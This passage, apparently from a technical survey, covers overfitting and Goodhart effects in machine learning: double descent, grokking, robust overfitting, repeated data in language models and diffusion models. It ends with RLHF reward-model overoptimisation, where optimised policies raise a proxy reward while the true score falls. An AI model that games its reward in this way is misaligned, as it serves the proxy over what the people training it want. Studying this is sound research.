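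Belkin and colleagues reported a similar curve for networks with both layers trained, using 4,000 images of digits. Test error peaked at about 40,000 parameters (one for each combination of image and class), or about 50 hidden neurons. This result now looks doubtful. As *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) points out, Belkin and colleagues started each network below that size from the trained weights of the next smaller one, but started the larger networks from random weights. Test error begins its second fall exactly where the starting method changes, so the change may have caused the fall. The 2026 paper still finds double descent in random features and in random forests, which average many decision trees.

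*Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) reproduced only part of the curve with trained networks on MNIST. Test error fell steadily as the networks became wider, with no peak. But the paper reports that ten or fewer neurons were enough to fit the training data, so the experiment could reveal little about networks too small to fit it perfectly.

The evidence from deeper networks is stronger. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found the pattern when they varied either the size of a network or the number of epochs (passes through the training data). In one of their main experiments, described in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024), they made 15% of the labels in CIFAR-10 wrong and trained versions of ResNet-18, a standard image network, on it for up to 4,000 epochs.

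To explain both patterns, they defined effective model complexity as the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error on average. A network can fit more examples if it is larger or trains for longer. They conjectured that increasing this complexity lowers test error when it is well below or well above the actual number of training examples, but may raise test error when the two are close. Some co-authors wrote in a blog post, *Deep Double Descent* (2019), that "barely overfitting" the data does harm but going "all in" on overfitting often doesn't.

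Under this conjecture, more data can also worsen test performance. For example, a procedure that can fit up to 20,000 noisy images is far past the peak when trained on 5,000, but at the peak when trained on 20,000, where it may do worse. The journal version of *Deep double descent* reports cases where four times as much data made test performance worse.

The size of the peak depends strongly on wrong labels. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) trained ResNet-18 networks of several widths on CIFAR-10 with up to 10% of labels randomised, averaging ten runs for each setting. With less than 2.5% noise, test error showed no second descent over time at any width. With 10% noise, the second descent was strong in wide networks and weak or absent in narrow ones. In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022), with 20% noise, the second descent appeared only in networks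 wide enough to fit all the labels. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) finds that label noise makes the peak higher and moves it to larger networks, but that the peak is not universal. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) cites all forms of double descent as being strongest under label noise.

Parameter counts are a poor guide to where the peak in test error will be. Belkin and colleagues estimated that fitting ImageNet, with about a million images in a thousand classes, might take a billion parameters. They concluded that the classical U-shaped curve better described most ImageNet networks. But Zhang and colleagues had already fitted 95.2% of random ImageNet labels with Inception V3, which has about 25 million parameters. A network gets a label right if the correct class scores highest, which is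 easier than matching an exact target value for every class.

Developers may rarely see the double descent peak. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that it is no longer expected with common practices such as early stopping. This may be why studies of how language models and image transformers improve with size generally don't find it. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* says that physicists described double descent about three decades before Belkin and colleagues.

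### Test accuracy that arrives late

With noisy labels, test error can fall, rise and then fall again. In some tasks without noise, a network first memorises its training data and learns the general rule much later. Alethea Power and colleagues described this in *Grokking* (2022), using small tables of mathematical operations. For division modulo 97, they trained a network on half of the 9,312 equations and had it complete the rest. They represented every number as an arbitrary symbol.

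Training accuracy was almost perfect within 1,000 steps, while test accuracy was still close to chance. Test accuracy took nearly a million steps to reach the same level. The network had apparently learned the structure of the problem. For modular addition, plots of its output weights often showed the numbers arranged in a circle, as they are in modular arithmetic.

Weight decay, which penalises large weights, greatly improved generalisation in these tasks. A plausible reason is that the penalty keeps pushing the weights towards smaller values after the network has fitted every equation, and a general rule may need smaller weights than a long list of memorised answers. If so, the late improvement came partly from the penalty, not only from lower training loss.

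Early stopping after 10,000 steps without progress on the test equations would have left a developer with a network that had learned almost nothing general. But these tables are small and free of noise, and follow an exact rule that covers every case, so developers can't infer from them that a stalled model will improve with more training.

### Longer training that makes image models less robust

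Adversarial training has given some of the clearest evidence that further training can do harm. An attacker can often make an image classifier fail with pixel changes too small for a person to notice. Adversarial training is meant to prevent this. At each training step, developers search for the small change to each image that most increases the loss, then train on the altered images. They aim for low robust test error, which is the share of new images that the classifier gets wrong when an attacker may alter them.

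In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter tracked robust test error during training on four image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This error was lowest soon after they first reduced the step size. Further training kept lowering the error on altered training images, but robust test error rose by several percentage points on some datasets. They had not added any wrong labels, so this kind of harm does not require label noise on the scale of the double-descent experiments.

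Robust test error still rose during training in larger networks. Rice and colleagues found double descent in network size here too, but it did not explain the rise. They tried several penalties and forms of data augmentation, but none on its own did much better than stopping early. Early stopping also matched the gains of almost all the more elaborate methods proposed since the original form of adversarial training. Some of the apparent progress had therefore come from comparing new methods with a baseline trained for too long.

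### When cross-entropy rises but accuracy improves

The developers in these experiments usually trained on cross-entropy but reported accuracy. If a network gives the wrong answer, the correct one had a probability of at most one half, so that example adds at least ln 2, or 0.69, to the total loss. Hence

$$\text{error rate}\;\le\;\frac{\text{average cross-entropy}}{\ln 2}.$$

On 50,000 training images, an average cross-entropy below about 0.000014 guarantees that the network gets every image right.

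Peter Bartlett, Michael Jordan and Jon McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, proved a more useful guarantee for problems with two classes. It compares a model with the best possible predictor. For cross-entropy, one consequence is

$$\text{excess test error}\;\le\;\sqrt{2\times\text{excess test cross-entropy}}.$$

If a model's test cross-entropy is within 0.0002 of the lowest possible value, its error rate is within 2 percentage points of the lowest possible rate. Given enough data and a rich enough class of models, a convex loss of this kind leads to the best classifications exactly when it has a negative slope at the point where the model is undecided. The error-rate guarantee applies to test loss, so it doesn't limit the gap between training and test performance. It also holds in only one direction, because a model can have excellent accuracy and terrible cross-entropy.

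Overconfidence is the usual reason. Suppose a two-class model gets every training example right, with a score of *s* in favour of the correct class, and gets 5% of test examples wrong by the same margin. The loss is ln(1 + *e*<sup>−*s*</sup>) on a correct answer and ln(1 + *e*<sup>*s*</sup>) on a wrong one. Increasing *s* always lowers the training loss, but it makes the model more confident in all its answers, which raises the loss on the wrong ones.

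| Score *s* | Test accuracy | Training cross-entropy | Test cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.049 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 95% | 0.00005 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 96% | 0.00005 | 0.40 |

In the last row, the model has also corrected a fifth of its mistakes. Its test cross-entropy is still twice its value at a score of 3, so a developer who stopped training at the lowest test cross-entropy would have a less accurate model.

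Daniel Soudry and colleagues (2018), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that when a linear model can classify its training data perfectly, gradient descent on cross-entropy increases the weights without limit, roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. The boundary between the classes slowly approaches the one that stays as far as possible from the nearest training points. Test accuracy can improve as the boundary moves, while the loss on any test example that remains misclassified keeps growing.

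*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) reports this in a deep network. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, test error fell from 29% to 27% while test cross-entropy was rising. The network was no longer calibrated, meaning that it was right less often than its predicted probabilities implied. Guo and colleagues largely corrected this by dividing all the scores by one number, chosen on validation data. In the last row of the table, dividing by about 3.1 would reduce test cross-entropy from 0.40 to 0.17, below its value at any earlier stage, without changing any answers.

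Whether such a run has overfitted therefore depends on the developer's goal. Further training helped if they need only the most likely class, but it did harm if they need reliable probabilities, although they can mostly undo that harm afterwards.

### Where further fitting did harm

The table sorts these runs by the outcome of further training, using "strong" in the looser sense that the target gets worse.

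| Training run | Target | As training loss kept falling | Goodhart effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, true labels | Test accuracy | No benefit from stopping early | None or benign |
| ImageNet, no explicit penalties | Test accuracy | Fell from 63.2% to 59.8% | Strong |
| Wide networks, noisy labels | Test error | Rose, then fell again | Strong for a time |
| Modular division | Test accuracy | Stalled, then became almost perfect | Weak for a time |
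| Adversarial training | Robust test error | Reached a low point, then rose | Strong |
| CIFAR-100, deep network | Test cross-entropy | Rose | Strong |
| CIFAR-100, same network | Test accuracy | Improved | None or benign |

The ImageNet figures come from Zhang and colleagues, who selected the best accuracy during training using the same test images, so that accuracy is slightly too high. With 50,000 images, though, the standard error is only about 0.2 points, so chance cannot explain the 3.4-point drop from the best accuracy to the final one. Training on altered copies of the images raised the final accuracy to 72.95%, a larger gain than stopping early would have given.

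Except with random labels, the final model in all these runs was still far better than an untrained one, which would get about 0.1% of ImageNet images right. An untrained network that gives all ten CIFAR-10 classes equal probability has a cross-entropy of 2.30. If it fits random labels and becomes 99% confident in every answer, its test accuracy stays at about 10%, but its test cross-entropy rises to at least 6.1.

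## Experiments with fresh and repeated data

The networks in the previous section were trained on the same examples many times. Developers of large language models have usually trained for a single epoch, so the model is trained on nearly every passage only once. The training loss on each new batch is then a direct, unbiased estimate of test loss, as long as the developer measures it before updating the model on that batch.

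### Learning from each example once

Suppose the bus operator never uses a trip twice. At each step it records a new pair of trips, one past one set of roadworks and one past three, and moves the slope halfway towards the best slope for that pair. The slope before each step does not depend on the new pair, so the pair's loss at that slope equals the test loss on average. The table compares this with the earlier run that reused a single pair, again averaged over all possible disturbances.

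| Step | Expected test loss, same pair reused | Expected test loss, new pair each time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.00 | 25.00 |
| 1 | 10.63 | 10.63 |
| 2 | 7.66 | 7.03 |
| 3 | 7.23 | 6.13 |
| 4 | 7.28 | 5.91 |
| 5 | 7.37 | 5.85 |
| limit | 7.50 | 5.83 |

With new trips, expected test loss never rises. It levels off at 5.83 instead of 5 because each step also follows the noise in the latest pair. If the operator took smaller and smaller steps, test loss would approach 5.

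If the operator measures the loss just after a step, the result understates the loss on new trips. In the long run, the loss on a new pair averages 5.83 before the step but only 3.33 just after it, because the slope has moved towards those two trips. Averaging the loss over a whole run overstates the final model's loss, because the average includes the model's poor early predictions.

Training loss matches test performance only on data from the same source as the training batches, so fresh records would not have stopped the stroke model from predicting billing codes.

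### The same images many times, or new ones each time

Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, made this comparison with image classifiers. They trained each network twice with the same settings, once on 50,000 images for 100 epochs and once on five million images for one epoch. Both copies therefore took the same number of steps. The test error of the ordinary network then splits into two parts:

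$$\text{test error, reused images}=\text{test error, fresh images}+\text{bootstrap error}.$$

The bootstrap error is the difference in test error between two copies of a network, one trained on repeated images and the other on fresh ones. CIFAR-10 has too few images to train the second copy, so the researchers generated six million similar ones with a diffusion model and labelled them with a classifier that was 98.5% accurate. They measured soft error, which is one minus the probability that a network gives to the correct class. Across 500 randomly chosen architectures, the soft errors of the two copies were often within 3% of each other at the end of training.

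Reusing images opened a large gap between training and test error but hardly changed test error. The result also suggests that some architectures may generalise better because they learn faster from fresh images. The researchers compared a convolutional network with a fully connected one that could represent all the same functions and more. Both fitted the 50,000 training images almost perfectly, but the convolutional network did much better on new ones. It also learned much faster when trained only on fresh images, with no training set to memorise. A larger training set helped mainly because the network took longer to fit it, so test error could keep falling for longer.

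Generated images may be unusually easy to learn from. A classifier supplied their labels, so the labels follow a fixed rule and contain little random noise for a network to overfit. However, the researchers also found similar test errors on real photographs of dogs and birds when they compared 120 epochs on 10,000 photographs with fewer than eight on 155,000.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers ended each comparison once training error on the reused images fell below 1%, which leaves out the stage when further fitting is most likely to do harm. Test cross-entropy also differed sharply between the two models, because the one trained on reused images became overconfident in its predictions. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that the bootstrap error was larger with small samples or without altered copies of the images, and that it can be large in linear regression, as it is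 in the bus example.

### A little text repeated many times

Even a single pass through a web dataset repeats some text, because developers' filters miss some of its many overlapping documents. Developers also repeat sources they consider especially good. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, studied how this repetition affects language models. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens. In their main runs, 90% of the tokens were new and the rest came from a small subset that the model saw many times.

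When an 800-million-parameter model saw 0.1% of the data 100 times, its test loss was nearly as high as a 340-million-parameter model's. Repeating a larger subset a few times did little harm, and so did repeating a tiny subset a very large number of times. The harm peaked between these extremes, at about the point where the model's loss on the repeated text approached zero. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that memorising the subset uses up much of the model's capacity at that point.

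This harm appeared in larger models after fewer repetitions. With 122 repetitions, models of up to 100 million parameters followed the usual trend of lower loss with size, but larger ones had losses well above that trend. When 90% of the tokens were repeats, test loss could fall, rise and fall again within one run, as in epoch-wise double descent.

Repeated training data damaged models' ability to copy text much more than their overall test performance. To test copying, the researchers gave models the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter book 11 times in a row and measured how well they predicted it. When 3% of training tokens were repeated the most harmful number of times, models copied only as well as models a third of their size, although their overall test loss matched that of models about 15% smaller. The repeated data also weakened induction heads, the parts of a network that find an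 earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it.

A developer who watched only the average training loss could miss this harm. If the loss on the repeated tenth of the tokens fell from 3 to 0 while the loss on new tokens stayed at 3, the average would fall from 3 to 2.7. The loss on the new tokens alone, measured before each update, would still be an unbiased estimate of test loss.

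Extrapolating from these runs suggests that training on the same text just twice could make models with hundreds of billions of parameters perform worse. Hernandez and colleagues expect less harm in practice because developers train such models on far more than 100 billion tokens, and training past the peak helps.

### What another pass is worth

Repeating a whole dataset is less harmful than repeating a small part of it very often. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, 2023) trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters to measure the benefit of each extra pass over the data. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes on 44 billion tokens had a validation loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single pass on 178 billion tokens. On 19 language tasks, the researchers found no significant difference between repeated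 and fresh data for up to about four passes, after which scores began to drop.

They assume that each pass over a token is worth a fixed fraction less than the pass before it. For *U* unique tokens and *R* repetitions (one less than the number of passes), the amount of fresh text with the same value is approximately

$$D'=U+15.4\,U\left(1-e^{-R/15.4}\right).$$

The fitted constant of 15.4 means that each pass is worth about 6% less than the previous one. However often a developer repeats the data, the total never exceeds 16.4 times the value of one pass. The predicted test loss is

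$$L=1.87+\frac{521}{(N')^{0.353}}+\frac{1488}{(D')^{0.353}},$$

where *N*′ is the number of parameters, with a similar discount for those beyond the best number for a single pass.

Suppose a developer has 10 billion tokens in some language and trains a model with 510 million parameters, which is the best size for one pass over that data.

| Passes | Equivalent fresh tokens | Predicted loss | Predicted loss if all text were new |
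|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 billion | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| 4 | 37 billion | 2.59 | 2.58 |
| 16 | 106 billion | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| 40 | 152 billion | 2.48 | 2.43 |
| 100 | 164 billion | 2.48 | 2.40 |

Training for four passes over the same text is almost as good as training for one pass over four times as much text. Going from 40 passes to 100 takes two and a half times as much computation but has almost no effect on the predicted loss.

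In this formula, extra passes can stop lowering the test loss but can never raise it, although in the experiments they sometimes did. A model with 146 million parameters trained on 100 million tokens, for example, had its lowest test loss after 59 passes, and further passes raised it. Before fitting the formula, Muennighoff and colleagues removed most of the runs in which repetition raised the loss, arguing that a developer could stop training earlier.

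Stopping training at the first rise in validation loss can also be a mistake. Galactica's developers stopped training their language model for science at the start of the fifth pass through the data, after validation loss rose slightly. Muennighoff and colleagues saw similar rises at the start of new passes in their runs, but these soon disappeared.

Training loss also failed as a proxy for test performance in these runs. With the total number of tokens held fixed, models trained on more repetitions of a smaller dataset had lower training loss but higher test loss. A developer who chose between them by training loss would have picked the model with the least unique data.

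*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) proposes a formula in which repeating data can harm the model. It fits an ordinary scaling law to single-pass runs, then uses that law to predict the loss of repeated runs as if every token were new. The actual loss is higher than predicted, and the gap grows faster than linearly with the number of repetitions, especially for large models and small datasets. The new formula counts each repeated token at full value and adds a separate term for overfitting that grows with repetition.

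### Training when text runs out

Repetition matters more when computation grows faster than the supply of text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) cite forecasts that each year the amount of web text grows by about 3%, while the computation developers use for pretraining grows fourfold. They asked how to train the best possible model on a fixed amount of text with no limit on computation.

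In one experiment, researchers trained models on 200 million tokens. With ordinary settings, validation loss began to rise after too many passes over the data. Making the model larger also eventually hurt performance, even when they chose the best number of passes for each size. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

Stronger weight decay prevented this. Developers commonly set it to 0.1, but the best values were 0.8 for the model with 150 million parameters and 3.2 for the two largest models. With weight decay, step size and number of passes tuned, every increase in model size lowered validation loss. This matches the result for linear models, where the best ridge penalty removes the peak in test loss.

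Averaging several separately trained models helped further. The table gives validation loss. Its extrapolated rows come from curves fitted to smaller models and groups.

| Training on 200 million tokens | Validation loss | Source of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Best model with ordinary weight decay | 3.75 | Measured |
| One model with 300 million parameters, tuned weight decay | 3.57 | Measured |
| One infinitely large model, tuned weight decay | 3.43 | Extrapolated |
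| Average of eight models with 300 million parameters each | 3.32 | Measured |
| Average of infinitely many, infinitely large models | 3.17 | Extrapolated |

The models that worked best when averaged together had each trained for more passes, with weaker weight decay, than the models that performed best alone, so they fit the training data more closely. This may help because the members then learn different patterns, and averaging cancels many of their individual errors. A developer who picked members by their individual validation losses would therefore pick the wrong ones, even though those losses come from held-out data.

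Much of the gain remained when the researchers trained a single small model, with 300 million parameters, on the original text plus text generated by a group of eight models. This model reached a loss of 3.36.

These models were small, with at most 1.4 billion parameters each, and the largest dataset had 1.6 billion tokens. Kim and colleagues estimate that their best method would need about a fifth as much data as ordinary training to reach the same loss. They predict a similar reduction for larger datasets, but nobody has tested this at the scale of commercial models.

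### Diffusion models and hundreds of passes

An ordinary language model is autoregressive, meaning it predicts each token from the ones before it. A diffusion language model learns to restore randomly hidden tokens. Training hides different tokens on each pass, so the same text gives the model a new task each time.

Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 autoregressive models and 100 diffusion models on up to 100 million unique tokens. With all 100 million tokens, the best autoregressive model had a validation loss of 3.71 after 50 passes, and more passes raised the loss. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 passes, the most they tried in that comparison, with no sign of overfitting. The two losses are not strictly comparable because a diffusion model's loss is only an upper bound on its cross-entropy,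 so the comparison favours the autoregressive model.

When they fitted Muennighoff and colleagues' formula to their own runs, the constant was about 31 for autoregressive models and about 500 for diffusion models. The autoregressive value is about twice the original 15.4, so the table of passes above is only a rough guide for other settings.

In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in larger models. When trained on one billion unique tokens repeated 96 times, autoregressive models got worse as they grew from 1 to 8 billion parameters, while diffusion models improved. A diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion unique tokens did about as well as an autoregressive one trained on 1.5 billion. Diffusion models also overfit eventually, but much later. When new text was plentiful, autoregressive models did better for the same amount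 of computation.

Researchers disagree about why diffusion models have an advantage over autoregressive models. Prabhudesai and colleagues credit the variety of orders in which a diffusion model predicts tokens. When they trained autoregressive models on the same text in 16 different orders, validation loss came close to that of diffusion models, while randomly hiding input tokens did not help. Ni and colleagues found that adding noise helped autoregressive models but did not close the gap. By contrast, *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of the advantage to randomly hiding tokens, and reports that autoregressive models can match or beat diffusion models if trained with dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) and weight decay.

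Some of the reported advantage may come from weak baselines. Prabhudesai and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1, which Kim and colleagues found far too low for repeated data. A fair test would tune such penalties for both kinds of model on the same text. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tests which diffusion-style changes to the training task reduce overfitting in autoregressive models.

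### Whether task accuracy follows validation loss

In Kim and colleagues' experiments, models with lower validation loss also made fewer mistakes on three sets of science and common-sense questions. The researchers chose their methods by validation loss alone and ran these tests only at the end, so they had not selected for high scores on them. Their best group of models beat the best model with ordinary weight decay by 9% on average.

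They obtained similar gains by continuing to train an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, on mathematical text. A group of eight models trained repeatedly on the same 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% across three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained once on 73 billion tokens with standard settings. Stronger weight decay did not help in this case.

In Prabhudesai and colleagues' experiments, the diffusion model did better on most tasks, but slightly less consistently than they describe. It scored higher on eight of nine tests with 100 million unique tokens and on seven of nine with 500 million. On one of the eight tests it won at 100 million, which used yes-or-no questions, both models scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

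Ni and colleagues report that validation loss can rise without task performance getting worse. They attribute this to overconfidence, as with the image classifier that became more accurate while its test cross-entropy rose. This need not contradict Kim and colleagues, who mostly compared models they had tuned to avoid overfitting. Validation loss can be useful for choosing between well-tuned models but unreliable for deciding when an overconfident model has stopped improving.

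The source of the validation text also matters. Ni and colleagues trained models on text of low, medium and high quality. Higher-quality text gave better task scores, but the medium-quality text gave the lowest validation loss. The validation text came from a different web collection than the training text, so the validation loss was not strictly test loss.

### How much a model can memorise

A model's capacity to memorise helps explain why four passes over the data are safe in one experiment while repetition is harmful in another. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this capacity by training models on random data. Random data contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. GPT-style models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. As the sets of real text grew, models memorised more until they reached capacity,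 then memorised less about individual examples and generalised more.

We can use this figure for a rough calculation. Kim and colleagues' model with 300 million parameters could store about 1.1 billion bits. At a validation loss of 3.57, which is 5.2 bits per token, the unpredictable part of their 200 million tokens was about 1.0 billion bits. The model therefore had enough capacity to memorise nearly everything in its training text that it could not predict. Muennighoff and colleagues' model with 8.7 billion parameters could store about 31 billion bits, but the unpredictable part of its 44 billion tokens was about 140 billion bits. It could not have memorised most of that part, however many passes it made over the data.

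The figure of 3.6 bits does not hold for every model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar test on another family of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. Earlier work on made-up facts found about 2 bits, according to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026). At 0.8 bits, Kim and colleagues' model could have memorised only about a quarter of the unpredictable part of its text. Test loss can also rise before a model has memorised everything, so a developer cannot use capacity alone to decide when to stop training.

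### When pretraining loss stops being informative

Developers usually pretrain a language model on general text and then fine-tune it for other tasks. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reports that models with the same pretraining loss can differ in how well they do on those tasks. In three comparisons, models did better if they had trained for longer after their pretraining loss levelled off, if they were larger, or if they were trained with a standard method instead of one designed to produce poor solutions.

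More text would not remove these differences, because the models also have the same loss over the whole source. Here implicit bias selects among models that predict new text equally well, not just among those that fit a training sample equally well.

In that paper, it helped to keep training after the loss levelled off. Nakkiran and colleagues similarly found that a fully pretrained image model did better than an early checkpoint from the same run when both were fine-tuned on 2,000 pictures.

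But longer pretraining can also make a model adapt less well to later tasks. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) calls this "catastrophic overtraining" and attributes it to the model becoming more sensitive to changes in its parameters. The paper reports the effect in several pretrained models of different sizes and designs. Its theory implies that the harm is greatest when the later task differs strongly from pretraining, and that penalties during fine-tuning may not prevent it. The paper does not settle which pretraining settings make the problem worse.

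This would be a strong Goodhart effect even if the model never saw the same text twice and had no generalisation gap. Most of the experiments on repeated data measure the loss on ordinary text, so they could not detect this effect. To find it, a developer would have to save copies of the model during pretraining, fine-tune each one and compare their results on the later task.

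## Experiments in which the objective itself is wrong

A misspecified proxy stays wrong however many examples of the same kind developers collect, unlike the bus operator's slope of 2.4, which more trips would correct. Developers often face this problem after pretraining, when they want a language model to give answers that people find helpful. Nobody can write a formula for helpfulness, so people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. They then optimise the language model, called the policy in this setting, for a high score from the reward model. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

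The procedure puts one proxy on top of another. Developers fit the reward model to a limited number of comparisons, then train the policy on a limited number of prompts. More comparisons and prompts would reduce the error from both steps. But people sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right, and with more comparisons the reward model would learn that preference more precisely.

### A reward that favours a rare bad answer

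*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A prompt has three possible answers, with qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Before optimisation, the policy gives each of the first two 49% of the time and the third 2% of the time. The reward is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times the score for some irrelevant feature. If this score is 1 for the third answer and 0 for the others, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst answer has the highest reward. Yet reward and quality have a correlation of 0.82 across the policy's answers before optimisation.

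RLHF usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty of λ times the KL divergence (the measure used in PAC-Bayes bounds) of the new policy from the old one. The policy that maximises this objective gives each answer its old probability times *e*<sup>reward/λ</sup>, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

| Penalty λ | KL divergence (nats) | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
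| No optimisation | 0 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 3.05 | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Quality initially rises because the policy shifts from the second answer to the first. With the weakest penalty, the policy gives the third answer 86% of the time, and quality falls well below its starting value. More data would not change this outcome, because the reward was not estimated from a sample.

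### A gold model in place of human judges

To see such a turning point in a real system, researchers need to know the true score at every stage of optimisation, and human judgements are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. They held out a tenth of the pairs and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against a proxy and measured the policies' gold scores.

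The experiments used two optimisation methods. In best-of-*n* sampling, the policy generates *n* answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-*n* sampling, this has a simple formula. Consider an answer that beats a share *u* of the starting policy's answers on the proxy. It is *nu*<sup>*n*−1</sup> times as likely to be the best of *n* as it was to be a single draw. If no answers tie, averaging the logarithm of this ratio gives

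$$\mathrm{KL}=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For *n* = 64, this is 4.16 − 0.98 = 3.17 nats. The researchers used its square root as their distance, *d* = √KL, which is 1.78 in this case. The gold scores closely followed two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

Here α and β are constants fitted separately for each method, and the starting policy has a score of 0. The first curve peaks at *d* = α/2β, where the score is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/2β, the location of the peak, as the peak score.) The second curve peaks at *d* = *e*<sup>α/β−1</sup>, where the score is β*d*. The second curve has an infinite slope at zero, so it probably fails for very small amounts of optimisation.

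The table shows how the first curve behaves, using made-up values of α = 1 and two values of β.

| Answers per prompt *n* | KL divergence (nats) | Distance *d* | Gold score, β = 0.25 | Gold score, β = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.99 | 1.38 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 1.69 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 1.91 |

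With β = 0.25, the score peaks at about 147 answers. Halving β doubles the peak score and moves the peak to about 24 million answers, so a modest improvement in the proxy can make selection safe for far more answers.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* curve using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to *n* = 60,000. This is better evidence for the curve than a good fit to data they had already seen.

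KL divergence is less useful for comparing the two methods. Reinforcement learning had a much larger KL divergence than best-of-*n* for the same improvement or the same harm. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting either score. The methods looked more alike when the researchers compared them at equal proxy scores, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. OpenAI, where the three researchers worked, reports in an explanatory post that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation typically reached a KL divergence of about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall.

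### Too few comparisons, too small a model, or the wrong judge

The proxy reward models could be wrong for two reasons. They were trained on a limited number of comparisons, which can cause estimation error. They were also smaller than the gold model, so some might have been unable to match it even with unlimited comparisons, which would be misspecification.

The researchers varied the number of comparisons used to train a reward model with 12 million parameters. More comparisons raised the gold scores and reduced the harm from heavy optimisation, so part of the harm came from the reward model's failure to generalise. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

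Adding new comparisons improved the reward model more than repeating the same ones. Random guessing gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686, and four passes gave 0.684. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons took the same number of steps as the four passes but gave 0.655, and the policy optimised against that reward model had a much better gold score.

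With the number of comparisons fixed at 90,000, larger reward models had a smaller β. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with size, so the later and higher peak came almost entirely from the smaller β. These results do not isolate the effect of misspecification, however, because larger models also tended to learn more from the same comparisons. Reward models with equal validation loss seemed about equally robust to optimisation whatever their size and amount of training data, but Gao and colleagues call the evidence for this weak.

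A larger policy did not exploit the reward model faster. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The larger policy started from a better score and improved less. Only two sizes were tested, so this is weak evidence about much larger policies.

Gao and colleagues attribute the α term partly to regressional Goodhart and the β term mainly to extremal Goodhart, which occurs as the policy's answers move away from those the reward model was trained on. Independent, normally distributed noise alone could not have made the gold score fall.

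The experiment does not measure how the gold model differs from what people want. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer that a small proxy ranked highest out of 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The highest-ranked of 100 was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. The highest-ranked of 30,000 was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge, so the gold model makes mistakes too. An ordinary RLHF project would not even have a gold score to show that the tornado answer was bad.

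### Why the true reward turns down

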